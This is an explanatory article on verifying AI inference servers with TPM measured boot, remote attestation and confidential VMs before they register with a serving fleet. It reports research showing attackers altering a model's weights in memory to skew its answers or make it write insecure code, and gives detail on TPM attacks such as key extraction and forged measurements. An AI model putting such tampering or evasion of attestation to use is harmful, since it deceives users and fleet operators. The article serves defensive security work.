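# Attesting AI model servers with TPMs and trusted execution environments before registration

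## What a registration check on an AI server must establish

In computer security, attestation means proving to a remote party, with signed evidence, what hardware and software a machine runs. The technique predates today's AI systems, but companies that serve AI models have a growing use for it. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the main specifications in this area, says in its statement *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that machines now run models and data too valuable to entrust to them without proof. Before a new server joins a group that already handles users' requests, a person, or more often a program, has to decide whether to admit it.

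### The fleet, the gateway and the registry

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. To answer prompts, a server loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic) and runs a serving program that turns each prompt into a reply. Such a server is called a host. Each host can handle a limited number of requests at a time, so a company with many users needs many hosts and may rent some from other companies.

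Users send requests to a gateway instead of choosing a host themselves. The gateway is a single address that forwards each request to a host with the right model and spare capacity. It finds that host in a registry, a list of the hosts in the fleet with their addresses and models. OpenRouter is a public example, and it has little first-hand information about the machines behind it. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, describes it as a middleman offering more than 600 models on the servers of more than 80 providers. Private fleets are organized in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* puts the model service behind a gateway or load balancer, and adds an encrypted store for the weights and a key broker, which releases the decryption key to hosts that qualify.

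After a new machine boots and starts its serving program, it registers by sending the registry a message with its address, the models it offers and some credential. A registration hook, the code that runs at this point, accepts or refuses the request. If it accepts, the registry adds an entry and the gateway can start sending users' prompts to the machine, whose replies go out under the fleet operator's name. In a fleet that encrypts its weights, the machine also gets the key to them. A whitepaper on confidential inference from Anthropic is about protecting user data and model weights, but a fleet operator also has to care about the replies.

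The simplest hook checks only the credential. This may be an API key, a secret string that the operator issued earlier, or a certificate, a signed file that links a public key to a name. With a certificate, the host must also prove that it holds the matching private key. Either check shows who holds a secret but gives no information about the machine. If an attacker breaks in through a faulty driver and replaces the operating system's kernel, the API key is still in the same file and the machine can still register. An attacker who copies the file to a laptop can register the laptop as well. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights*, a practitioner's article, describes the same weakness in the access roles that cloud companies assign to GPU machines. The role keeps working even if someone swaps the container image, the package of software that the machine runs.

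### Two events of late 2026

On 29 October 2026 the firmware-security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on attacks below the level of the model. Its accompanying blog post, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), presents the work as a joint demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure can affect a model's reasoning without being detected by conventional security tools. 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

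An attacker can change a model's weights after the operator has hashed the file on disk, matched the result to the expected hash and loaded the file, so a registration check on the file alone can miss the attack. Once the weights are in memory, along with the system prompt and everything else that shapes a reply, a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter them. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes that phrase from the report, and says Eclypsium calls the difference between the file that passed the check and the memory that produces the answers an "integrity gap". *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives the report's list of components with enough privilege, which runs from software and firmware to memory controllers and management processors, and calls the host machine the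 easiest target. It also gives the example of a coding model that, after a small change at runtime, tends to write code with weak certificate checks.

All of this assumes an attacker who already controls something powerful on the machine. It is good evidence of what such an attacker can do, but not of how often attackers get that far. 何 reports NVIDIA's reply that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block such routes. That may well be right, but a fleet operator would still need to know whether a given host has the protections switched on, and malware on a compromised host can misreport this.

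The other event concerned commercial providers and real break-ins. From July to November 2026, a team under HD Moore at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. The prompts contained bait, mainly fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The keys were different in every prompt, so anyone who tried to log in with one revealed which prompt they had read.

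At least three providers had intruders, and none knew until Dragos told them. Cornelißen dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. At one provider, the thieves took every request that the researchers had sent during several short periods, and somebody tested some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some with a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), the promise that a provider doesn't routinely store prompts or replies after handling them. These details come from the community's longer Chinese account, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that a privacy flag doesn't help when an attacker is already inside the provider's systems.

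On 22 November, OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. OpenRouter removed some of the 125 only as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting the bait method for continuous use and tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. It also wants "appropriate assurances and validation" before an endpoint returns to the list, but doesn't specify what would count.

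The three break-ins contradict Rašić's argument that there was no security breach, only providers that broke their promises. The argument fits other findings better. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, acknowledged that its own security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and had automatically opened some of those addresses. No intruder was involved, and the software did what MiniMax had built it to do. A check on the machine would have to deal with both kinds of failure, which call for different evidence.

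Bait is also limited because it exposes a leak only after the prompt has been sent, and only if whoever reads the prompt acts on the bait. This explains the interest in checking hosts before sending them prompts.

### Four cases to test a check against

An impostor is a machine other than the one its registry entry describes. Its owner may have stolen a key, or may be a paying partner who has registered a cheap computer as a data-centre server. The machine may not run a model, and may instead forward each prompt to another company's service. Dragos found something similar in a resale marketplace, where the lowest bidder gets the request. According to the Chinese account, the sellers the researchers traced looked like private individuals on home internet connections. The account adds that requests through an aggregator often pass through more than one layer of forwarding, each of which can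 see the full text.

An attacker may also have altered the firmware or operating system of a genuine server, whose model, location and serial number would all still be correct. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* describes flaws that would have let a remote attacker plant a backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers that would survive reinstalling the operating system. The backdoor would sit in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that administrators use to manage the server remotely, and could control all the software on the machine. Eclypsium sells products that defend against this kind of attack, but the severity score it cites, 9.3 out of 10, accompanies an NVIDIA advisory.

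A hostile operator attacks the workload from a host they run and are authorised to log in to. The prompts belong to users and the weights may belong to another company, but an administrator on an ordinary server can read both. This is the hardest case for a check that only looks for unauthorised changes, because the approved operating system already lets its administrator read them, so there may be no such changes to find. The marketplace sellers could read and keep customers' prompts just by turning on request logging.

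A server with genuine hardware and approved system software can still run the wrong model. A deployment script may fetch last month's weights, or someone may put a compressed version on the server to save memory and forget to update the registry. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports an audit of six AI serving systems that already used hardware attestation. The audit found nine recurring classes of failure. In some instances, verification could pass even though the model was not the expected one, so users would have had no cryptographic proof that they were getting the model they were paying for.

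### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

The evidence in all these cases rests on a few standard tools.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the input gives a different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash; brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a 500-gigabyte weights file.

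A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the machine uses it. If a program measured itself while running, a malicious version could report the hash of the good one. In a measured boot, the firmware hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after, and so on up to the operating system. Nothing measures the first piece of code, so everybody has to take it on trust. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects. A match identifies the software but does not show that it is good. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it leads to something concrete, such as an audit of that exact version. The hash also describes the software only as it was at loading, which is why Eclypsium's integrity gap is a problem.

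Measurements are useless if anyone can forge them, so the device signs them. It keeps a private key *sk* and computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with *sk* signed exactly that message.

The verifier must still establish whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, and in a certificate chain each certificate certifies the key that signed the next. The maker of a security chip uses a root key to certify an intermediate key, which it uses to certify the key inside each chip. The verifier needs only the root's public key in advance and can check every link below it. The chip maker's certificate links a key to one piece of hardware, which is designed to keep the private key from ever leaving, whereas a website's certificate links a key to a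 domain name, and the website's owner can copy the private key to any machine.

Last comes the nonce, a random number for one use only. The verifier picks a fresh nonce *n* and sends it to the host, and the device signs the nonce together with the measurement:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. Without *n*, an attacker could record good evidence on Monday, alter the machine on Tuesday and replay the recording on Wednesday. Without the certificate chain, the attacker could sign with a home-made key. And without *m* the verifier would know that a genuine chip had answered and nothing else. Even with all of them in place, an impostor could pass the nonce to a genuine machine elsewhere and hand in that machine's answer, which is a relay attack. Preventing it means linking the evidence to the network connection.

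### What a TPM and a TEE do

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip on the server's main board, or a firmware component with the same function, that stores measurements and signs reports of them. As the machine boots, each stage sends the TPM the hash of the next. The TPM keeps the hashes in registers, called PCRs, that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value, so an attacker who takes over the kernel after boot can't rewrite the record of the boot. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM returns a quote, which is a signed report of what the registers contain. The TPM only records the hashes it receives, and it does not stop software on the host from reading memory. It helps against impostors and altered machines, but a hostile operator working from an approved operating system can still produce a valid quote.

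A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates so that the host's own software can neither read nor alter it. In AI serving, it is usually a confidential VM, a whole virtual computer inside the protected area, on processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The hardware encrypts the VM's memory and signs a report with a measurement of its initial contents. As NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes it, the protection covers a host administrator who tries to read the VM's memory and an attacker who tries to pull unencrypted weights off a disk. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), vulnerable serving code inside the VM, or an application that logs its own prompts. The TEE is therefore the main defense against a hostile operator, provided that the software inside is trustworthy. In November, by Kang's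 account, an attacker could read inference requests at Phala, one of the companies whose incident notices OpenRouter lists, even though the TEE hardware worked as designed.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Vendors use their own terms for these exchanges. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defined a common vocabulary in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*.

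| Role | Task | In a serving fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The host that wants to join |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against reference values and a policy | A service of the fleet operator, a cloud company or a chip maker |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The registration hook; often the key broker too |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to sign truthful evidence | The maker of the TPM, processor or GPU |
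| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Firmware vendors, and the team that builds the server's software |

One organisation can fill several roles, but if the company that owns the hosts also runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, a customer has to take its word, just as it would without attestation. The Trusted Computing Group similarly argues that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, so that separation is becoming harder to find.

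RFC 9334 also describes two ways to route the messages. In the passport pattern, the host sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to the relying party. In the background-check pattern, the host gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

A passport suits a host that has to join several gateways, because one result can serve for all of them and the verifier can be offline when the host presents it. However, the result can be out of date. If an attacker alters the machine at noon, the hook will still accept that morning's result until it expires. With a background check, the hook can require a fresh nonce for each registration, but nobody can register while the verifier is down. The background check is probably the better fit for a decision made at a single moment. Neither pattern offers much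 protection against changes after admission. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, when its remote service compares the signed reports from the GPU and the processor with known-good values before the VM receives any secrets.

Both patterns assume that the relying party will refuse a host that fails. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log that nobody reads. It also explains that an operator might be tempted to leave the results unread because hardware and software faults can make a healthy machine fail, and one bad signal can lead to the rejection of equipment worth millions.

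## Collecting boot evidence from a TPM

A server begins producing evidence moments after it powers on, long before it can connect to a network to register. The processor first runs a small piece of firmware, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls the core root of trust for measurement (CRTM). This code begins the measured boot by sending the TPM a hash of the rest of the main firmware. The firmware then measures the boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system, and the boot loader measures the kernel.

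### Extending a register

An ordinary boot can produce more than a hundred measurements, and a TPM typically has 24 PCRs. The TPM therefore folds each measurement into the value that a register already holds:

new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ measurement)

The specification calls this operation extending. The registers that record the boot go back to their starting value, normally zero, only when the TPM resets. On a sound machine, that happens only when the whole server restarts.

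A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Let the function be

new = (7 × old + *m*) mod 101

where mod 101 means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose that the firmware's measurement is 12, the boot loader's is 30 and the kernel's is 45.

| Measurement | Calculation | PCR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader, 30 | 7 × 12 + 30 = 114 | 13 |
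| Kernel, 45 | 7 × 13 + 45 = 136 | 35 |

If the last two measurements arrive in the opposite order, the register goes from 12 to 28 and ends at 24. The final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their content.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the boot loader with one whose measurement is 31. Before starting the new loader, the firmware extends the register with 31, which brings it to 14. The loader then controls the machine and can send the TPM any number as the measurement of the kernel. The true value, 45, would bring the register to 42, but the verifier expects 35. Because the toy function is easy to reverse, the loader can solve 7 × 14 + *m* ≡ 35 (mod 101) and send the answer, 38, which brings the register to 35.

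With a real hash function this last step is infeasible, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output. A malicious loader can still record false measurements of everything that starts after it, but it can't remove its own measurement from the register.

### Replaying the event log

The number 35 doesn't reveal which three programs ran, so the host also keeps an event log that lists every measurement with its register and a short description. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, covers routers and switches, but its method also works for servers. It treats the registers only as a way to certify the log.

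The verifier replays the log by starting from the initial value and extending it with each logged measurement in order, then compares the result with the value the TPM signed. In the toy example, a log of 12, 30 and 45 replays to 35. On the host with the bad loader, the register holds 42, so submitting the clean log would produce a mismatch. The true log replays to 42 but contains 31, which isn't among the reference values. Because replay exposes edits, the log needs no signature of its own, and the host can store it anywhere.

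Real logs are longer and messier. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, part of the manual for a VPN program, shows one with 136 measurements, from an Intel machine running Ubuntu Linux. PCR 8 received 67 of them because GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, records there every command it executes. PCRs 3 and 6 ended with identical values because each received only one measurement, a standard separator that the firmware adds before it hands over to the boot loader. The log also has three entries that the firmware never extended into a register. One of these gives the starting value of PCR 0, which is 3 on this machine. A verifier that started from zero would calculate the wrong value for PCR 0 even if the host were healthy.

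The descriptions in a log are less trustworthy than the hashes. For a program file, the register depends on the file's hash, so an attacker can change the file name listed beside it without affecting the replay. Dasharo, a firmware project, also warns that the log alone is rarely enough to understand the measurements, because its format is limited.

After a successful replay, the verifier still has to decide which hashes are good. The crudest policy is a list of accepted final PCR values. Keylime, an open-source attestation system for Linux, supports such lists, but its documentation describes them as fragile because an update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel changes the final value. In the Ubuntu log, GRUB even recorded an unused menu entry for starting Windows, so editing that entry would have changed PCR 8. For large deployments, Keylime's documentation recommends a policy that checks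 each log entry. Firmware makers can help by publishing the hashes they expect, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines file formats for this.

The verifier can also judge code by its signer. According to the Trusted Computing Group, this works when the log records a program's signer as well as its hash. This saves a lot of maintenance because a new kernel from an accepted company passes without a new reference value. However, an old kernel from the same company also passes, even if it has a known security hole. In its specification, the group therefore expects systems that need to revoke particular versions to record both the signer and the hash.

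### What each register covers

By convention, different PCRs cover different parts of the boot, so a verifier can accept a change in one part and still check the others. The firmware controls PCRs 0 to 7, and the operating system has its own range. The table follows UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list that Linux developers keep so that their programs don't use the same PCR for conflicting purposes.

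| PCR | Contents | Typical reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code of the main firmware | Firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware details | New processor or memory |
| 2 | Start-up code from add-in cards | Different card, or an update to its code |
| 4 | Boot loader | Boot loader update |
| 5 | Disk partition table | Added or removed partition |
| 7 | Secure Boot state and certificates | Secure Boot switched on or off, new certificates |
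| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel's command line | Edited boot menu |
| 9 | Files that GRUB reads, including the kernel | Kernel update |
| 10 | Linux's record of files opened after boot | Newly measured file |
| 11 | Unified kernel image | Kernel update |

PCR 1 typically covers serial numbers, so two otherwise identical servers can have different values, and one reference value can't serve a whole fleet. The kernel's measurement goes into PCR 9 on a machine that starts with GRUB, and into PCR 11 on a machine that uses a unified kernel image, a single file with the kernel and its start-up files. On the Ubuntu machine in strongSwan's example, PCR 11 was still zero, so a policy that checked only PCR 11 would not verify the kernel there. The policy has to match the way the fleet's machines boot.

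PCR 7 concerns Secure Boot, a firmware feature that refuses to start a boot loader without an accepted signature. Measured boot doesn't block anything. The Trusted Computing Group says a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report it accurately. Secure Boot keeps most unsigned code from starting, and PCR 7 shows the verifier whether Secure Boot was on and which certificates it accepted. The host's own settings menu is not reliable evidence of this, because it can display "enabled" even when Secure Boot is off.

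### The first code in the chain

No earlier program measures the CRTM. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that if the first measurement in PCR 0 is untrustworthy, every later measurement in the chain is in doubt. The CRTM is a root of trust, which the Trusted Computing Group defines as a component whose misbehaviour cannot be detected. An attacker who can rewrite the memory chip that holds the CRTM could install a version that sends the TPM the original firmware's hashes and then starts altered firmware. The resulting quote would show no sign of the change.

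Hardware makers have responded by making the processor itself check the first code. *Measured Boot*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, names Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot. In both, the processor validates a module from the manufacturer, which then validates the initial firmware before it runs. *Measured Boot* adds that a Boot Guard mode in which the module would also take the first measurement "was never deployed". That seems to be wrong or out of date, because the first measurement in strongSwan's log is labelled "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM". The protection works only if the server's maker switched it on at the factory, so a fleet operator should ask about it before buying.

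The usual PCR assignments cover code that the main processor runs, so a backdoor in the baseboard management controller may leave PCRs 0 to 7 unchanged.

### What a quote contains

To request a quote, the verifier sends a nonce and a list of PCRs. Software on the host passes both to the TPM with the TPM2_Quote command and specifies the signing key. The tutorial *What Attestation is* shows that the TPM signs more than the PCRs.

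| Field | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|
| Fixed header | Shows that the TPM generated the message |
| Nonce | Shows that the quote is fresh |
| Digest of the selected PCRs | Anchors the replay of the log |
| Clock, with a flag for whether it may have run backwards | Puts quotes from one TPM in order |
| Reset count | Reveals restarts |
| Restart count | Reveals sleep and wake-up |
| TPM firmware version | Reveals a TPM with a known flaw |
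| Signature | Links all of this to one key |

The quote contains a single hash over all the selected PCRs, so the host sends the individual values and the log separately. Neither is signed, but the verifier can replay the log, hash the resulting values together and compare that hash with the signed one in the quote. The two will differ if any log entry has been altered.

The reset count helps detect whether a host has restarted since registration. If a host registers with a count of 41 and later produces a quote with 42, it has restarted in between and may now be running different software.

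A TPM can also sign outside data, so an attacker could otherwise forge a quote with the expected PCR values and submit it for signing. To prevent this, the TPM begins every message it generates about itself with the header FF 54 43 47 (the last three bytes spell "TCG"), and it will not sign outside data that begins with those bytes using an attestation key.

### Proving that two keys are in one TPM

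The verifier also needs to know that the key that signed a quote is inside a genuine TPM. Checking this is harder because a TPM uses different keys for identity and signing.

The endorsement key (EK) is the TPM's built-in identity. The TPM derives it from a secret seed, and the TPM's maker usually supplies a certificate for the public half. On most TPMs, however, the EK can decrypt but can't sign. Its uniqueness also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who saw the same EK in several places could link one computer's activities. The Trusted Computing Group encourages separate signing keys for this reason. The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key (AK). Software on the host can have the TPM create an AK at any time, but a new AK has no certificate.

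Suppose that a host sends in an EK certificate and the public half of an AK. EK certificates aren't secret. An attacker could copy one from a genuine server, generate an "AK" in ordinary software and sign quotes with any PCR values at all. Credential activation rules this out. Google, in a guide to one of its software libraries, calls it "a poorly documented TPM concept", and Google's *Credential Activation* tries to make up for that. Put slightly more simply than in the specification, it works like this:

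1. The host sends the EK certificate and the AK's public part, which consists of the public key and a list of the key's properties.
2. The server checks the certificate and the properties. It then computes the AK's name *N*, a hash of the public part.
3. The server runs MakeCredential. It picks a secret *c* and a random seed *s*, and derives two keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ from the seed. It sends the host three things: *b* = Enc(*k*₁, *c*), a check value *t* = HMAC(*k*₂, *b* ‖ *N*), and the seed, encrypted to the EK. HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with *k*₂ can compute.
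4. The host passes all this to its TPM with the command ActivateCredential and points to the two keys. The TPM decrypts the seed with the EK, derives *k*₁ and *k*₂, and works out the check value again from the name of the AK that it actually holds. If the result equals *t*, it decrypts *b* and returns *c*.
5. The host sends *c* back to the server.

The attacker with the copied certificate fails at step 4 because only the genuine TPM can decrypt the seed, and that TPM doesn't hold an AK with the name *N*.

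In step 2, the server must compute the AK's name itself and check the key's properties. If it accepted a name from the host, an attacker could complete the exchange with the name of a real AK and submit a different public key for checking quotes. The properties show whether the AK can leave the TPM and whether it signs only data that the TPM has produced or checked. An AK without these restrictions could pass the exchange and still be useless as evidence.

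*What Attestation is* also describes a faster variant, in which the server encrypts a certificate for the AK instead of the secret and doesn't wait for an answer. Only a genuine TPM could decrypt the certificate, so using it later proves that the TPM is genuine. The operator must keep these certificates out of public logs, because an attacker with a software key could otherwise copy one without having to decrypt it.

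Credential activation doesn't show which computer the TPM is in, and a host could forward the whole challenge to another machine's TPM.

### Keylime's registrar

Keylime has an agent on each host, a registrar, a verifier and a command-line tool called the tenant. The registrar keeps a list of TPM identities. Unlike a gateway's registry, it doesn't determine which servers may handle requests.

When the agent starts, it has the TPM create a new AK and sends the registrar an identifier for the host, the public halves of the AK and EK, and the EK certificate if there is one. The registrar runs MakeCredential, the agent runs ActivateCredential, and the registrar records that the AK belongs to the EK. An administrator can then use the tenant to check the EK certificate against a store of certificates from accepted makers and to enroll the host with the verifier. By default, the verifier contacts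 the agent and collects a quote, the PCR values and the logs. Keylime also has a mode in which the agent connects to the verifier, which suits rented hosts behind somebody else's firewall.

A registration hook that treats an entry in the registrar as approval could admit a software imitation of a TPM. The registrar's exchange shows that two keys are in the same TPM, but the EK certificate is checked separately. An imitation with a home-made EK can pass the exchange because both keys are in the same imitation.

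### Device identities from the factory

Even a valid EK certificate identifies only a TPM, not the server it is in. To link the two, the Trusted Computing Group specifies a platform certificate, in which the server's maker vouches that a particular TPM is in a particular machine. A more convenient option is a pair of keys that the maker has the TPM generate in the factory. Keylime's *IDevID and IAK* explains that the initial device identifier (IDevID) identifies the machine and the initial attestation key (IAK) signs evidence. The maker's certificate authority checks that both keys are in the TPM, much as Keylime's registrar does for an AK, then issues certificates that can include the server's serial number. The identity should last for the life of the product.

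These certificates let a fleet operator compare the serial number of a registering host with the one on the delivery note. This helps detect a partner who registers a cheap computer as a data-centre server, because that computer has no certificate from the server's maker. At registration, the IAK signs a statement about the new AK, which extends trust from the factory key to the key that signs quotes.

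By default, Keylime's registrar accepts a host with only an EK. Administrators can require the factory keys by changing the tpm_identity setting. The scheme relies on the manufacturer having run its factory properly, and it gets more complicated when equipment passes through other companies, such as resellers, before it reaches the customer. For such equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues suggest platform certificates or a local identity installed after manufacture.

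### Files opened after boot

A serving host starts most of its software after the kernel has started. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) also records these programs. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends PCR 10. According to strongSwan, the list begins with a boot aggregate, a value computed from PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the list to the preceding boot.

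A policy determines which files are measured. strongSwan's machine used a built-in policy that covers programs, shared libraries and every file the administrator account reads. This is thorough, but it makes the measurement list noisy, because the administrator account reads temporary files and logs with unpredictable contents. Programs also start in a slightly different order each time, which changes the value of PCR 10. The verifier therefore has no fixed value to compare it with, and has to replay the whole list and look up every entry.

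The allowlist for those look-ups has to contain the hash of every acceptable version of every file a host might use. Each software update brings new hashes, and if the list isn't ready before the update goes out, healthy hosts fail attestation. An operator can shorten the list by excluding some directories, but then an attacker can run programs from those directories without causing attestation to fail. Keylime can check a signature on each file instead, which takes much less upkeep but accepts old versions with valid signatures.

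IMA has a gap that particularly affects AI servers, because much AI serving software is Python code, which the interpreter reads as data. Under the policy in strongSwan's example, the kernel measures such a file if the administrator account reads it. When the serving program runs under an ordinary account, as good practice recommends, its Python files can go unmeasured. An operator who wants them measured has to write a broader policy and accept a longer log.

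All of these measurements describe files as they were when loaded. After researchers altered a model's weights in memory in the demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA, every PCR could still have held its approved value, and a fresh quote would have passed. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks of running memory from their scope because researchers are still working on that problem. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes the TPM from the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce a system's security. The TPM lets an outsider determine whether an attacker has compromised that base, and in some uses it can also help stop a system from starting when the base isn't in order.

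### Attacks on discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

Every kind of TPM uses the same protocol, but some kinds make it much harder than others to steal a key or fake a measurement.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the main board, usually with some protection against tampering. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky reported at the Black Hat security conference that, after six months of work, he had placed a probe inside an Infineon chip, read its internal traffic and extracted secrets. An attack like that costs too much for most purposes and affects one chip at a time. The ROCA flaw, disclosed in October 2017, was much more dangerous for a fleet. A code library in many Infineon TPMs generated weak RSA keys, and an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without access to the machine. An attacker who recovered an AK's private key this way could sign quotes with invented contents.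 Infineon supplied new firmware, which is one reason for a verifier to check the firmware version in a quote.

The wires between the TPM and the processor are another weak point. In 2021 the Dolos Group, a security company, read a laptop's disk-encryption key from these wires and decrypted the drive. Measurements travel over the same wires, so someone who could also change the traffic could replace a bad hash with a good one before it reached the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group counts this path among the parts that everyone has to trust.

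The TPM 2.0 specification itself also had a flaw. In 2018 researchers described how an attacker could keep the TPM from saving its state when a computer went to sleep, then reset the PCRs and fill them with good measurements. Each affected machine needed new firmware to fix this. Servers rarely sleep, but an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to put one to sleep.

A firmware TPM runs as a program in a protected part of the main processor or its chipset. It has no exposed wires to a separate chip, but it shares hardware with much else. In 2019 academic researchers published the TPM-Fail attacks, which recover signing keys from small differences in how long a TPM takes to sign. They recovered keys from Intel's firmware TPM within minutes. The same approach worked on a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, so a separate chip would not have been a sure defence. In 2023 researchers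 at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the voltage of AMD's security processor. They needed two to three hours of physical access to the machine, which the owner of a rented host has and a remote attacker doesn't.

A virtual TPM is a software TPM that the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, provides to each virtual machine. Cloud customers normally get this kind. If the hypervisor is sound, a virtual TPM can be about as secure as a firmware TPM, because software inside the virtual machine can't reach it. But whoever controls the hypervisor can copy the keys and write any PCR values they like, unless the virtual TPM runs inside a confidential VM. Virtual TPMs in public clouds also often lack an EK certificate, so the verifier has to ask the cloud company whether a key is real. Software bugs are another risk. In 2023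 the security company Quarkslab disclosed two memory errors in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which makers of virtual TPMs had reused. One let a malicious command write two bytes past the end of a buffer.

A fleet operator can base its policy on these differences. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an EK certificate may identify the TPM's maker and the level of security evaluation it has passed, and the quote includes the firmware version. A hook could, for instance, accept a firmware TPM in the operator's own locked data centre but require stronger evidence from a host that outsiders can physically open.

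## Collecting evidence from a confidential virtual machine

A TPM can record how a host started, but the host's administrator can still read everything in its memory afterwards. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). A confidential VM removes most of that access and produces evidence that it has done so.

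### Memory that the host cannot read

When a confidential VM starts on an AMD server, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random encryption key for the VM. The memory controller uses this key to encrypt data as it is written to memory and decrypt it as it is read back. Software on the main cores has no access to the key, so an administrator who dumps the VM's memory gets ciphertext. The CPU also encrypts the VM's registers whenever it pauses the VM and hands control to the hypervisor. In Intel's design, the hypervisor has to create and schedule confidential VMs through the TDX module, which is Intel software that runs in a special processor mode.

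Even without the encryption key, an attacker could swap two of the VM's encrypted pages or put back an old copy of one, because the hypervisor decides where each page goes in physical memory. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table of which VM owns each page. The processor checks the table on memory accesses and raises a fault if something doesn't match. AMD's original SEV lacks this protection, and some cloud products still use it, so a hook should check which version the VM uses.

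The host can still stop the VM or starve it of resources. It can also see when the VM runs and everything the VM sends to a disk or network, so software in the VM has to encrypt that traffic itself. A GPU's memory needs separate protection. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), memory encryption is meant to protect against passive physical attacks, but the vendors exclude active ones, such as inserting a device on the memory bus. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the machine, so a customer who doesn't trust it to run the hypervisor still has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware.

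### What Intel TDX measures

Before a TDX VM starts, the TDX module hashes the VM's initial contents into a 48-byte value called MRTD. These contents are mainly the virtual firmware, which does the job that ordinary firmware does on a physical machine. MRTD can't change after launch. Software in the VM then records the rest of the boot in four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with almost the same operation as a TPM:

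RTMR[*i*] = SHA-384(RTMR[*i*] ‖ *x*)

where *x* is the new measurement. The table follows Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, a talk about tests on several public clouds.

| Value | Contents | What takes the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | TDX module |
| RTMR0 | VM configuration, ACPI tables | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | Kernel, boot parameters | Boot loader |
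| RTMR2 | Kernel command line, initial RAM disk | Linux |
| RTMR3 | Reserved | Software chosen by the operator |

ACPI tables describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The initial RAM disk, or initrd, is a small temporary file system that Linux uses while it starts.

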